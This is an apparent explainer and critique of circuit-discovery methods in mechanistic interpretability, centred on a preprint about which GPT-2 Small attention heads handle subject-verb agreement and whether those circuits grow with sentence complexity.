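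Greedy addition guarantees even less, since a head that was useful early in the search may be superfluous by the end. A researcher can check for this by trying to remove each head from the finished circuit. If a pass removes any heads, the check must be repeated, because others may now be removable. For 144 heads, this takes at most 10,440 tests, which is practical for GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuit is locally minimal, meaning that no single head can be removed, but a much smaller circuit may still exist.

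### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) asks whether an algorithm could find small circuits without searching through many candidates. In one version of the problem, the algorithm is given a network, a single input and a number u. It must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input, or report that none exists.

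They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't help in general either, since they proved that many of the hard versions have no efficient algorithm with a guaranteed approximation.

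These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained model might be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues proved them for multi-layer perceptrons, which have neurons but no attention heads, though the MLP blocks in GPT-2 are networks of this kind. The proofs describe how the difficulty grows with size, so they do not strictly rule out finding the minimum among 144 heads. But if NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution, as is usually believed, then no efficient method can find the minimum circuit in every network. Anyone who claims to have found the minimum circuit therefore needs an argument specific to their own case.

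Goals weaker than minimality are easier to meet. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a quasi-minimal circuit by repeatedly halving the range in which a necessary component must lie. This takes about eight tests for 144 heads, but the resulting circuit might contain only one head that matters and dozens that don't.

### When greedy deletion comes with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues found that a single pass of greedy deletion always gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

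Suppose greedy deletion kept head A because removing it made the circuit at that stage unfaithful. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without A, then by monotonicity that smaller circuit would stay faithful after we added back every head except A that was present when the algorithm tested A. But the result would be the same circuit that failed the test, so no such smaller circuit exists. The same argument applies to every head that the algorithm kept.

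The usual measures don't satisfy this condition. In the five-head example, P alone scores 3 and is faithful, but adding Q raises the score to 5. ACDC's rule also differs from the one in the proof, because it tests how much each deletion changes the divergence rather than whether the whole circuit remains faithful.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a much stricter test of faithfulness. The circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a small region, whatever values the excluded components take within an allowed range. Adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at its true value. If the test already covered that value alongside every allowed combination of values for the other excluded components, the addition cannot create a new failure.

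They also use blocking sets to find a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. In the earlier example, {A, B} is one, because every faithful circuit needs A or B. A faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set found, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection that does. In some runs, greedy deletion produced a circuit whose size equaled this bound, which proves that it was a minimum.

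The guarantees come from software that mathematically checks an entire region of inputs, which is slow. On an image-processing network with 72 components, Hadad and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on average to find a circuit guaranteed to be faithful across a region of inputs, while the ordinary method took a fraction of a second. Their other networks had as few as 8 components, and they ran the minimality experiments on one with 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. GPT-2 Small has about 12,000 times as many parameters. The researchers did not test a language model, and they acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

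### Testing published circuits for unnecessary parts

Statistical tests are more practical for language models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed one for minimality that looks at each connection in a circuit:

1. Remove the connection and measure the average change in the circuit's score.
2. Add a random path to the original circuit, remove one of the new connections, and measure the change again. Repeat this many times to learn how much an irrelevant connection typically matters.
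3. Flag the original connection as unnecessary if there is strong evidence that it beats the irrelevant ones less than 90% of the time.

The circuit fails if even one connection is flagged after a correction for the number of connections tested. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random connections for each of the GPT-2 Small circuits.

They also ran two other strict tests. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model each beat the other on roughly half of the prompts. Independence requires that the model's performance without the circuit have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.

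| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | tiny transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing a Python docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

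Both GPT-2 Small circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness went up and down as they removed more connections, so the circuit isn't monotonic in practice either. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so neither is arbitrary.

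This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that all 26 IOI heads matter. They counted a head as necessary if it had an effect after some other heads were removed, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup head's connections could easily look unnecessary in that test.

The failures also make search methods harder to evaluate. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC partly by how well it recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand, including these two. A method would score lower on this measure if it left out an unnecessary connection that the researchers had included.

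Passing the minimality test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test assumes that each connection matters unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass because there is too little evidence against it. The docstring circuit passed, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its connections without affecting faithfulness. In that small model, the random connections had almost no effect, so even a very weak connection could have a larger one. Because the test removes connections one at a time, it can also miss a group that is unnecessary as a whole, like Q, R and N in the five-head example.

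## Which attention heads did the GPT-2 Small study find?

Africa published his preprint in June 2025 as its only author. He had 80 hours for the project, which he gives as the main reason for using a greedy search. For the simplest prompts, such as "Alice", the search returned 12 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. But these prompts are an unusual test of agreement, and the full model does surprisingly badly on them.

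### Sixty-four types of prompt

Africa generated the prompts from templates, which let him change one property of the sentence at a time. Six properties with two values each give 2^6 = 64 types of prompt. He generated 100 prompts of each type, for 6,400 in total.

| Property | Value in the base prompts | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | singular ("Alice") | plural ("Alice and Bob") |
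| Negation | affirmative | negated |
| Opening words | none | a prefix such as "Surprisingly" |
| Kind of subject | name | pronoun |
| Tense | present | past |
| Kind of verb | regular ("walks") | irregular |

None of the properties adds an attractor, although the singular "Bob" in "Alice and Bob" comes close.

Half of the types have little to do with agreement. Except for "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form for every subject, as in "Alice walked" and "Alice and Bob walked". A model that gets "walked" right has chosen the right tense without matching the verb to the subject.

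### How well the full model does

On the base prompts, GPT-2 Small assigns the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average logit difference is 0.46, which makes the right form about 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one. The standard deviation is 1.73, almost four times the average, so the model often assigns the wrong form a clearly higher probability.

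Elsewhere, when comparing the model with the circuit, Africa gives the full model's accuracy on the base prompts as 0.70. The gap between 0.63 and 0.70 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07 for two independent samples of 100 prompts. For the same reason, differences of a few percentage points anywhere in the study are weak evidence.

Africa also reports precision, recall and F1 scores, but these add nothing here. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive examples that the model finds. Because every prompt counts as a positive example, a wrong answer is always a missed positive and never a false one. Precision is therefore 1.00 for every type of prompt, and recall equals accuracy. The F1 score combines the two:

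F1 = 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy)

An accuracy of 0.63 becomes an F1 score of 0.77, which looks better but contains the same information.

The next table gives the full model's accuracy for regular verbs in the present tense. The base prompts are in the top left.

| Subject | Affirmative | Affirmative with prefix | Negated | Negated with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
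| Singular pronoun | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Plural names | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Plural pronoun | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The low scores on the left are probably due more to the prompts than to any weakness in GPT-2 Small's English. A bare name doesn't indicate the tense. If the model gives "walked" a high probability, it will give little to either "walks" or "walk", and which of those two ranks higher may be almost arbitrary. "Walk" can also be correct after "Alice", since the text could be a fragment of "I saw Alice walk".

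The results for past-tense verbs fit this explanation. With a singular name and a regular verb, adding a prefix raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.94 in the past tense, but only from 0.63 to 0.69 in the present. The prefix seems to lead the model to predict a story in the past tense.

Uncertainty about tense doesn't fully explain the model's errors. "They walks" is wrong in any standard context, yet the model preferred the right form after a bare plural pronoun only 65% of the time. It may behave oddly at the start of a text.

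The negated prompts have much higher scores, possibly because of English grammar. In "Alice does not walk" and "Alice and Bob do not walk", the auxiliary ("does" or "do") marks the number, and the main verb is the same. If the prompt already includes the auxiliary, the model can choose "walk" without using any information about the subject. The average logit differences for singular and plural names without a prefix are also very similar, at 2.94 and 3.09. So a high score on negated prompts may not be evidence of agreement.

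### How the search worked

Africa first replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on another prompt and measured how the logit difference changed. He then built a circuit greedily, adding heads until it performed almost as well as the full model. To test each candidate circuit, he applied resample ablation to every head outside it and checked how well the model still chose the verb.

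Africa describes replacing a head's whole output, which is activation patching, though he calls it path patching. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies agreement in several languages, uses the clearer name "attention-output patching". The difference between the two methods matters most for early heads. A head in layer 11 can influence the verb only directly or through the MLP block in the same layer. A head in layer 0 can act through any later component, and patching its whole output measures all of those effects together. The method therefore produces a list of heads without showing how they connect.

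The list also doesn't include token positions. Africa's abstract gives the circuit's size as a fraction of the network's "component-token pairs", but the circuits in his results are sets of whole heads.

Africa justifies using resample ablation by citing Wang and colleagues' argument that it keeps the activations realistic. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in their own tests of the name-completion circuit. Resample ablation is also reasonable, but the results depend heavily on which prompts supply the replacement activations. If the replacement for "Alice" comes from another singular prompt, such as one with "Carol", a head supposedly outside the circuit still signals a singular subject.

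The search also left out the MLP blocks. Africa lists this as a limitation and says it makes the circuits only partial explanations. He describes ablating only heads, so all 12 MLP blocks presumably kept working in every test. This is a big omission, given how much MLP neurons contribute to agreement in other models.

It matters especially for the base prompts, where the subject is at the position where the model predicts the verb. The MLP blocks could encode that "Alice" is singular and raise the probability of "walks" without any head moving information between positions. Interpreting the circuit's accuracy therefore requires knowing the accuracy with all 144 heads ablated. If that were already 0.60, the 12 heads would add very little.

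### The 12 heads

| Layers | Heads in the base circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | L0H4, L0H8, L1H0, L1H1, L2H1, L2H6 |
| 3 to 8 | L6H0 |
| 9 to 11 | L9H4, L10H0, L11H4, L11H6, L11H7 |

With only these heads intact, accuracy on the base prompts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. Guessing would give 0.50, so the circuit recovers 75% of the model's advantage over guessing (0.15 out of 0.20). This is a fairer comparison than the ratio of raw accuracies, which is 93%, because that ratio ignores how well guessing would do.

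A circuit can have similar accuracy to the model but get different prompts right. If the model is right on 70 prompts out of 100 and the circuit on 65, there could be as few as 35 prompts that both get right. The average logit difference would also show whether the circuit's preferences are as strong as the model's, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Six of the circuit's 12 heads are in GPT-2 Small's first three layers, and five are in the last three. This doesn't really fit Africa's conclusion that the model relies mainly on a small group of heads concentrated in the later layers. By chance, each of these sets of layers would have three of the 12 heads on average, because each contains a quarter of the model's heads.

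The evidence that late heads have large effects is stronger. L11H7 had the largest effect in the single-head experiments. Africa also used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a head's output adds to each verb's logit without passing through later components. This method favours late heads, because early heads affect the logits mostly through other components. It may have contributed to the emphasis on later layers.

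He singles out L11H4, L11H6, L11H7, L0H4 and L0H8 as especially important, and reports that ablating them drastically reduces performance. He suggests they may do the core grammatical work. Even these five heads are split between the model's first layer (0) and its last (11).

Africa calls the base circuit "minimal" in the preprint's conclusion, but writes in the limitations section that some heads might be unnecessary and others might be missing. The limitations section is right, because greedy addition doesn't guarantee that every head is necessary or that none is missing. Removing each of the 12 heads in turn would at least show whether any single one is unnecessary. Africa recommends running ACDC on his prompts, which would test individual connections.

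### Why singular subjects are not enough

Every base prompt has a singular subject, so the correct verb form is always singular. A component that always favoured "walks" would look useful on these prompts even if it ignored the subject.

We can use the full model's results to estimate how much this could matter. To compare all the prompts on one scale, we take the logit of the singular verb ("walks") minus the logit of the plural ("walk"). With regular verbs and no prefix, the average is +0.46 after one name and −1.13 after two. Assuming that both sets use the same verbs, changing the subject from singular to plural moves the average by 1.59 in the right direction. So GPT-2 Small distinguishes singular from plural subjects, despite its poor accuracy.

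Now suppose that some component adds 1.0 to the logit of "walks" whatever the subject is. The average rises from +0.46 to +1.46 for singular subjects and from −1.13 to −0.13 for plural ones. The difference between them is still 1.59, so the model is no better at agreement. But if the logit differences follow a normal distribution with the standard deviations that Africa reports, the accuracies change like this:

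| Prompts | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subjects | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Plural subjects | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Both together | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On singular prompts alone, this component would seem to improve accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a greedy search could well select it. It would hardly help on a balanced set of prompts.

Some of the 12 heads may be of this kind. L11H7, for example, could favour the form with "-s" because it detects a singular subject, or it could favour that form after any name. The base prompts cannot distinguish these explanations, and a set with only plural subjects would have the same problem with the form without "-s". A better test is whether the circuit reproduces the swing of 1.59 when the subject changes.

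### Four proposed roles

Africa tried to work out what the heads do from their attention patterns on four short sentences: "Alice walks", "Alice walk", "Alice and Bob walk" and "Alice and Bob walks". He sorted the heads "very loosely" into four roles and called the analysis inconclusive.

| Role | Attention pattern | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-anchor | the verb attends strongly to the subject, and the attention changes with the subject's number | at most seven: L2H1, L2H6 and the five in layers 9 to 11 |
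| Diffuse subject-scanner | the verb attends broadly to all earlier tokens | L0H8, L1H0 |
| Conjunction-tracking | the verb or a plural subject attends strongly to "and" | L1H1 |
| Invariant | tokens attend mainly to themselves, or evenly to everything | L0H4, L6H0 |

Most of the evidence for the subject-anchors, which sound like what an agreement circuit needs, comes from the wrong position. Africa looked at what the verb attends to, but in the actual task the verb isn't in the prompt yet. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing a head does at "walks" can affect the prediction of "walks". The attention that matters is from "Alice" or "Bob". Africa noticed that changing the verb form had little effect on the attention patterns, and suggested this might be because the search had selected heads for predicting the verb.

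"Alice" is also both the subject and the first token in all four sentences, so they cannot show whether a head attends to it because it is the subject or because it comes first. Africa acknowledges that many heads, especially in layers 9 to 11, attended to "Alice" whatever the grammar of the sentence and may have nothing to do with agreement. Those layers contain five of the seven possible subject-anchors.

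Attention to the first token is very common in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified 35% to 63% of the heads in the models it examined as attending mainly to the first position when predicting the next token. A head that does this on every kind of text would look like a subject-anchor in "Alice walks", where the subject comes first. Adding an opening word would be an easy way to check. In "Surprisingly, Alice", a subject-anchor should attend to "Alice", while a head that attends to the first token should attend to "Surprisingly". Africa's prompts with prefixes would be suitable for this test.

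The claim that L1H1 tracks conjunctions has a different problem. The search selected this head for the base circuit using prompts with a single name and no "and", so it must have been selected for doing something else. It might also track the conjunction in "Alice and Bob", but this would have to be shown separately.

Other researchers have classified L6H0 differently. It is one of the four heads that Timkey and Linzen manipulated in their experiment on GPT-2 Small, and they took the list from Ryu and Lewis (2021). Heads were included if their strongest attention from the verb went to the subject at least 10% more often than a simple positional rule would find it. The rule was to pick the word just before the verb, where the subject most often is. L6H0 passed this test on a broader range of sentences, but Africa calls it invariant. The other three heads, L2H9, L3H6 and L4H3, aren't in his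 base circuit.

These findings may be compatible. A head can attend to subjects in many sentences and do something else in four very short ones. It can also affect a verb's form without attending from verbs to subjects. But the disagreement shows how much the role assigned to a head can depend on the sentences used to identify it.

Heads often have more than one role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them do several unrelated things. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much newer Anthropic model. Earlier work had identified a head that helps measure the width of a line of text. On a broader sample of text, the same head also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words.

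A head may attend to a word because of information that an earlier head added at that position, rather than because of the word itself. Luger and colleagues studied another head that tends to link places that don't belong together. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the residual stream. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Similarly, a head that attends to "and" might be responding to the conjunction itself or to information about "Alice" that an earlier head added there. For L1H1, that earlier head would have to be in layer 0.

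They also generated 185 sentences to test their idea. Each sentence listed five cities and said that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. Four sentences are enough to suggest a head's role, but a larger test like this is needed to establish it.

Even a large sample of attention patterns would still not show that the role affects the verb. When Wang and colleagues assigned roles to heads in the name-completion circuit, they used attention patterns, causal interventions and analysis of what the heads write to the residual stream. A similar experiment for L1H1 would use prompts such as "Alice and Bob" and block only the head's attention to "and". If the head helps the model recognise a plural subject, this should weaken the preference for "walk" more than blocking its attention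 to "Alice" does.

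## Did the circuit grow because the sentences were more complex?

After finding the 12 base heads, Africa asked how many more heads GPT-2 Small needs when the prompt is not just a singular name. He took one setting at a time, such as negation or pronouns, and measured how well the full model and the base circuit performed on it. He then searched for extra heads to close the gap. He calls the setting that combines all the others "complex".

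| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full-model accuracy | Share of the advantage over guessing that the circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Pronoun | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Plural | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 7% |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Prefix | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 74% |
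| Complex | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For example, the value for the plural setting is (0.53 − 0.50) / (0.88 − 0.50) = 0.08.

The head counts clearly rise, but Africa's tables suggest several reasons for this, most of which have little to do with complexity. He concluded instead that GPT-2 Small spreads its processing over more of the network as the language becomes more complex.

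### Africa's explanations

Africa gives a separate explanation for the large circuits in each setting. A prefix such as "Surprisingly" adds context that the model has to integrate across many layers. Past-tense verbs depend on cues about time. Irregular verbs depend on memorised forms, because no general rule produces them. For the complex setting, he suggests that many specialised components work together.

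He has a different explanation for the plural, negation and pronoun settings, where the circuits are small but perform badly. He suggests that the model might encode this information diffusely, partly in the MLP blocks that his search left out. But the MLP blocks seem to have kept working in every test. If so, they can't explain the poor performance, because the circuit and the full model had the same MLP blocks. The fall from 0.88 to 0.53 on plural subjects would then have come from ablating the other 121 heads.

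Africa writes that he would be sceptical of any conclusion drawn from these three weak circuits, since a greedy search can miss heads that only work in combination. This is sensible, but his conclusion still lists negation among the features that need more distributed processing. The negation circuit keeps only 7% of the model's advantage over guessing, so we can learn very little from it about how the model handles negation.

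Africa also has to explain why the full model does best on the complex prompts. One of his suggestions is that these prompts might activate several mechanisms that can each produce the correct agreement, which would protect the model against ablation. The complex circuit doesn't support this. It contains 125 of the 144 heads, and ablating the other 19 reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.80. A robust behaviour should survive a much larger ablation. The drop also makes it hard to accept his description of the 19 heads as mostly redundant or irrelevant. One of them, L2H9, is among the four heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects in Timkey and Linzen's experiment.

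He also suggests that the combined prompts make the task easier because they contain clearer cues. The full model's results fit this explanation much better.

### Three of the circuits barely work

A circuit's size should be interpreted alongside its performance. The plural circuit has 23 heads and an accuracy of 0.53. On 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.05, so the circuit might be no better than chance. The search stopped at 23 heads without finding a circuit that works, so the result does not show that GPT-2 Small needs 23 heads for plural subjects.

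It is unknown how many heads the plural circuit would need to keep the same 75% of the model's advantage that the base circuit keeps. The full model has 144 heads and an accuracy of 0.88, so accuracy must rise somewhere between 23 and 144 heads, but the number needed could be 40 or 140. Correcting for performance could therefore make the growth from the base circuit look larger. It could also completely reorder the settings, and their order is most of the evidence about complexity.

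The circuits perform unevenly because of the stopping rule. Africa stopped adding heads when they no longer meaningfully improved the circuit, even if its performance was still far from the full model's. The number of heads therefore partly measures how long adding heads kept improving the circuit. Across the eight settings, the correlation between the number of heads and the circuit's accuracy is 0.87. Africa takes this as a sign that complex language needs larger circuits, but almost any search would produce a similar correlation, because restoring more of the model usually restores more of its performance.

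Other researchers set a performance threshold and then count the components needed to meet it. Yao and colleagues count the top-ranked neurons needed to reach 50% on two causal tests, and an analysis in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

Africa's procedure includes testing the 12 base heads in every new setting, but the preprint doesn't give their accuracy in each one, so readers can't calculate how much the extra heads helped. For example, if the base heads already had an accuracy of 0.70 on prompts with a prefix, the 70 heads that Africa added would have improved accuracy by only 0.08.

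In the complex setting, the improvement per head must have been tiny. Africa added 113 heads and reached an accuracy of 0.80. Even if the base heads had got every prompt wrong, each added head would have raised accuracy by only 0.007 on average, or less than one prompt in 100. If the base heads had started at chance, the average would be under 0.003. Some of the added heads may have increased the logit difference without changing many answers. Others may have been accepted by luck, since resample ablation inserts randomly chosen activations, so the score varies a little between tests. A stricter rule for accepting heads could have given a much smaller circuit with nearly the same accuracy.

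### The search could only add heads

Every expansion started from the 12 base heads and removed none of them. No setting's circuit could therefore be smaller than the base circuit, even if the model needs only five heads for that setting.

Africa also reports that the five heads he considers especially important, including L11H7, are involved in every setting, but they are in every circuit because he put them there. His ablation result is separate evidence, but he gives no figures for it and doesn't compare it with ablating five other heads. Testing whether these heads recur would require starting each search from an empty circuit.

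Keeping the base heads may even have made some circuits worse. Because the base prompts all have singular subjects, some of these heads may favour "walks" after any subject. The search couldn't drop them, so they would lower accuracy in the plural and negation settings, where the correct verb in Africa's examples is "walk". These two settings have the lowest circuit accuracy. Africa suspects something similar, noting that plural subjects and negation reverse the correct form while most other settings don't. However, this doesn't explain the weak pronoun circuit.

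Yao and colleagues found an extreme form of this bias in the Pythia models early in training. Up to step 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, whatever the subject was. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test with only singular subjects. Yao and colleagues give credit only when a model gets both the singular and plural versions of a sentence right, and every model scored below 2% at this stage.

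### The larger circuits contain the smaller ones

Africa's lists of heads are nested. The plural circuit lies entirely inside the negation circuit, which lies entirely inside the past-tense circuit, which lies entirely inside the prefix circuit. If complex sentences required special mechanisms, different settings should instead add different heads, such as some for past tense and others for negation.

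| Smaller circuit | Larger circuit | Heads in both | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural (23) | Negation (29) | 23 | 13 |
| Negation (29) | Past tense (55) | 29 | 18 |
| Past tense (55) | Prefix (82) | 55 | 35 |
| Prefix (82) | Irregular verb (97) | 81 | 57 |
| Irregular verb (97) | Complex (125) | 95 | 85 |

The last column is for the case where both circuits contain the 12 base heads and the search picked the rest at random. The pronoun circuit also fits the pattern, since 21 of its 22 heads are in the plural circuit.

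Each circuit's list of heads begins with the 12 base heads, so the lists probably show the order in which the search added them. If so, the search next added the same 11 heads for plural subjects, prefixes and irregular verbs, though in a different order. All three circuits then had the same 23 heads. The search stopped there for plural subjects and continued for the other two.

The expanded circuits are therefore nearly a single ranked list of heads, cut off at different points. Africa might have ranked the candidates only once, or the same heads might matter for almost any prediction after a short prompt. Either way, the lists don't support his suggestion that past tense relies on a specialised subnetwork, because every head in the past-tense circuit is also in the circuit for prefixes.

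Africa also takes the many heads that the irregular and complex circuits share in layers 7 and 9 as a sign that the two settings use similar mechanisms, but circuits this large have to overlap. Each contains 11 of the 12 heads in layer 7, so they must share at least ten there, and they share exactly ten. Across the whole model, which has only 144 heads, two circuits of 97 and 125 heads must share at least 78.

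The nested lists don't rule out growth. GPT-2 Small might use one general set of heads for all these prompts but rely on more of them for some prompts than for others. That would differ from the preprint's finding, though, and showing it would require comparing circuits with equal performance.

### The complex prompts are the easiest for the model

GPT-2 Small gets 70% of the base prompts right and 100% of the complex ones. Judging by the model's behaviour, "Alice" is the hardest prompt in the study. The number of heads in the circuit has a correlation of 0.73 with the full model's accuracy, or 0.81 without the base setting. These figures are rough because there are only seven or eight settings, but they suggest that circuits are larger where the model is more accurate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if circuits grew as the task got harder.

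Complexity and difficulty may differ, since a long sentence can be complex and still leave no doubt about the next word. But separating the two requires an independent measure of complexity, and the study has none. The simplest measure would be the number of properties that differ from the base prompts. By that measure, pronouns, plural subjects, negation, past tense, prefixes and irregular verbs are equally complex, with one change each, yet their circuits contain between 22 and 97 heads.

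The model's higher accuracy may have contributed to the larger circuits. In the base setting, the full model is only 0.20 more accurate than guessing, so a few useful heads can nearly close the gap. In the complex setting, the gap is 0.50, so the search can continue for much longer before the circuit gets close to the full model's accuracy.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* reduces this problem by removing every example for which the model doesn't produce the correct verb form. The full model's accuracy is then 1.00 in each language, and the resulting circuits describe how it succeeds. In Africa's base setting, the model gets three out of ten prompts wrong, so a circuit that reproduced the model perfectly would also get them wrong.

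### Most of the settings change the task

Negated and past-tense prompts hardly test agreement, because the right verb form is almost always the same for every subject. The examples for the other settings show further changes to the task.

For past tense, Africa's example is "Alice", with "walked" as the right answer and "walk" as the wrong one. The prompt is the same as in the base setting and only the two words being compared have changed, so the sentence can't have become more complex.

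Irregular verbs raise a similar problem. In Africa's example, the prompt is again "Alice", and the model has to choose between "eats" and "eat". "Eat" has an irregular past tense, but its present tense follows the normal rule. So do the present tenses of other irregular verbs, apart from a few such as "be" and "have". The explanation that the model must remember individual forms might apply to "ate", but not to "eats" or "eat".

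The example for prefixes compares "walks" with "walked" after "Surprisingly, Alice". Both forms suit a singular subject, so this tests the choice of tense. If the other prompts with prefixes use the same comparison, the logit difference measures agreement in the base setting and tense in the prefix setting. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier findings that the circuit for a single task can change with the metric, the corruption method or the prompt template. Africa changed the template in some settings and the pair of answers in others, so we should expect some difference between the circuits even if complexity has no effect.

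A component that always favours the bare form "walk" could also look useful in the plural and negation settings. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* notes that English marks agreement only in the third-person singular, so the bare form is right for every other subject.

### What each setting seems to contain

The reported accuracies seem inconsistent with the study's description, which implies that each setting adds one change to the base prompts. Africa reports the full model's accuracy for a single change in one table and its accuracy during the circuit search in another, and the two don't match.

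A likely explanation is in the appendix, which lists the accuracy for each of the 64 types of prompt. One can average these accuracies over the 32 types that share a property. The average for "plural" includes plural prompts that also have a negation, a prefix, a past-tense verb or any combination of these.

| Setting | Base prompts with only this change | Average over all types with this property | Full model during the circuit search |
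|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Negation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Prefix | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pronoun | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Past tense | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Irregular verb | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The averages are within about 0.01 of the accuracies in the last column for all six settings, while the accuracies for a single change are off by as much as 0.31. This suggests that Africa ran each expansion on half of his whole grid. The preprint doesn't state which prompts each search used, so this would need to be checked against the code.

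The complex setting appears to be different. Africa mentions "the full unfiltered dataset" as one of his settings, and this could be the one he later calls complex. But the model averages about 0.87 accuracy over all 64 types, not 1.00. A perfect score does match the single type with all six properties switched on, which would be something like "Yesterday, they did not", followed by "eat". If that is the complex setting, the largest circuit in the study comes from prompts where the subject's number is irrelevant.

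If the six single-property settings are halves of the grid, the comparison between them changes in three ways.

First, the settings overlap heavily. Half of the plural prompts are also negated and vice versa, and the same is true of every other pair. So it isn't surprising that the circuits are similar, and a circuit's size can't be attributed to the property it is named after. The settings also have the same average complexity, since the prompts in each contain 3.5 of the six changes on average.

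Second, few of the prompts test agreement. Of the 32 types with a plural subject, 16 are negated and another eight are affirmative but in the past tense. Only the remaining eight, a quarter of the set, have a verb whose form depends on the subject's number. The proportion is also a quarter for prefixes, pronouns and irregular verbs, though it is lower for prefixes if those prompts compare tenses. It is zero for negation, and zero for past tense apart from "was" and "were".

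Third, the base circuit has to handle one type of prompt, while the expanded circuits have to handle 32. The heads useful for a mixture could combine several small sets, each sufficient for one type. A circuit for "Alice", "Alice does not" and "Yesterday, they" would then be larger than a circuit for any one of them, even if each takes only a few heads.

Variety could also make the ablation more disruptive. If the replacement outputs in the base setting all came from other singular prompts, ablating a head removed little of the information needed to choose the verb. In a mixed setting, the replacement for a head's output on "Alice" might come from "Alice and Bob" or "Yesterday, she did not", which would push the model towards the wrong verb form. The search would then have to restore more heads just to stop this interference. Whether this happened depends on which prompts supplied the replacements,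 which Africa doesn't specify.

Variety doesn't explain everything. If the complex setting is a single type of prompt, it should have needed few heads, yet its circuit is the largest of all. The base heads might not have helped there, or the search might have accepted many useless heads, but both explanations are guesses.

### What can be said for the growth claim

The best evidence for growth is the comparison between the base circuit, which has 12 heads, and the irregular-verb circuit, which has 97. They keep almost the same share of the model's advantage over guessing (75% and 74%), so the objection about unequal performance doesn't apply. The prefix circuit has 82 heads and keeps slightly less, 68%. These differences in size are too large to dismiss as sampling error in the accuracies, and the greedy search had the same weaknesses each time.

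A defender of the study could add that the pattern doesn't have to hold in every setting. Twelve heads nearly match the model on one kind of prompt, while Africa needed far more to reach high accuracy on others. Since he had set aside the weak circuits as unreliable, the remaining ones all fit the pattern.

These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that the base circuit is probably not a general circuit for choosing verb forms in GPT-2 Small. With the MLP blocks left in place, 12 heads were enough to reproduce most of the model's slight advantage over guessing on singular names, but the same search added 70 or more heads before it reached a similar share on the prefix and irregular-verb settings. This is useful to know because researchers typically find circuits with a narrow prompt format, which leaves it unclear how well those circuits apply to other formats of the same task (Nainani,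 Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

The comparison does not show that complexity caused the increase. The irregular-verb setting differs from the base setting in its verbs, and apparently also in the variety of its prompts, the words being compared and the model's accuracy. The comparison also does not show that 97 heads are necessary, because Africa didn't look for smaller circuits after the search finished.

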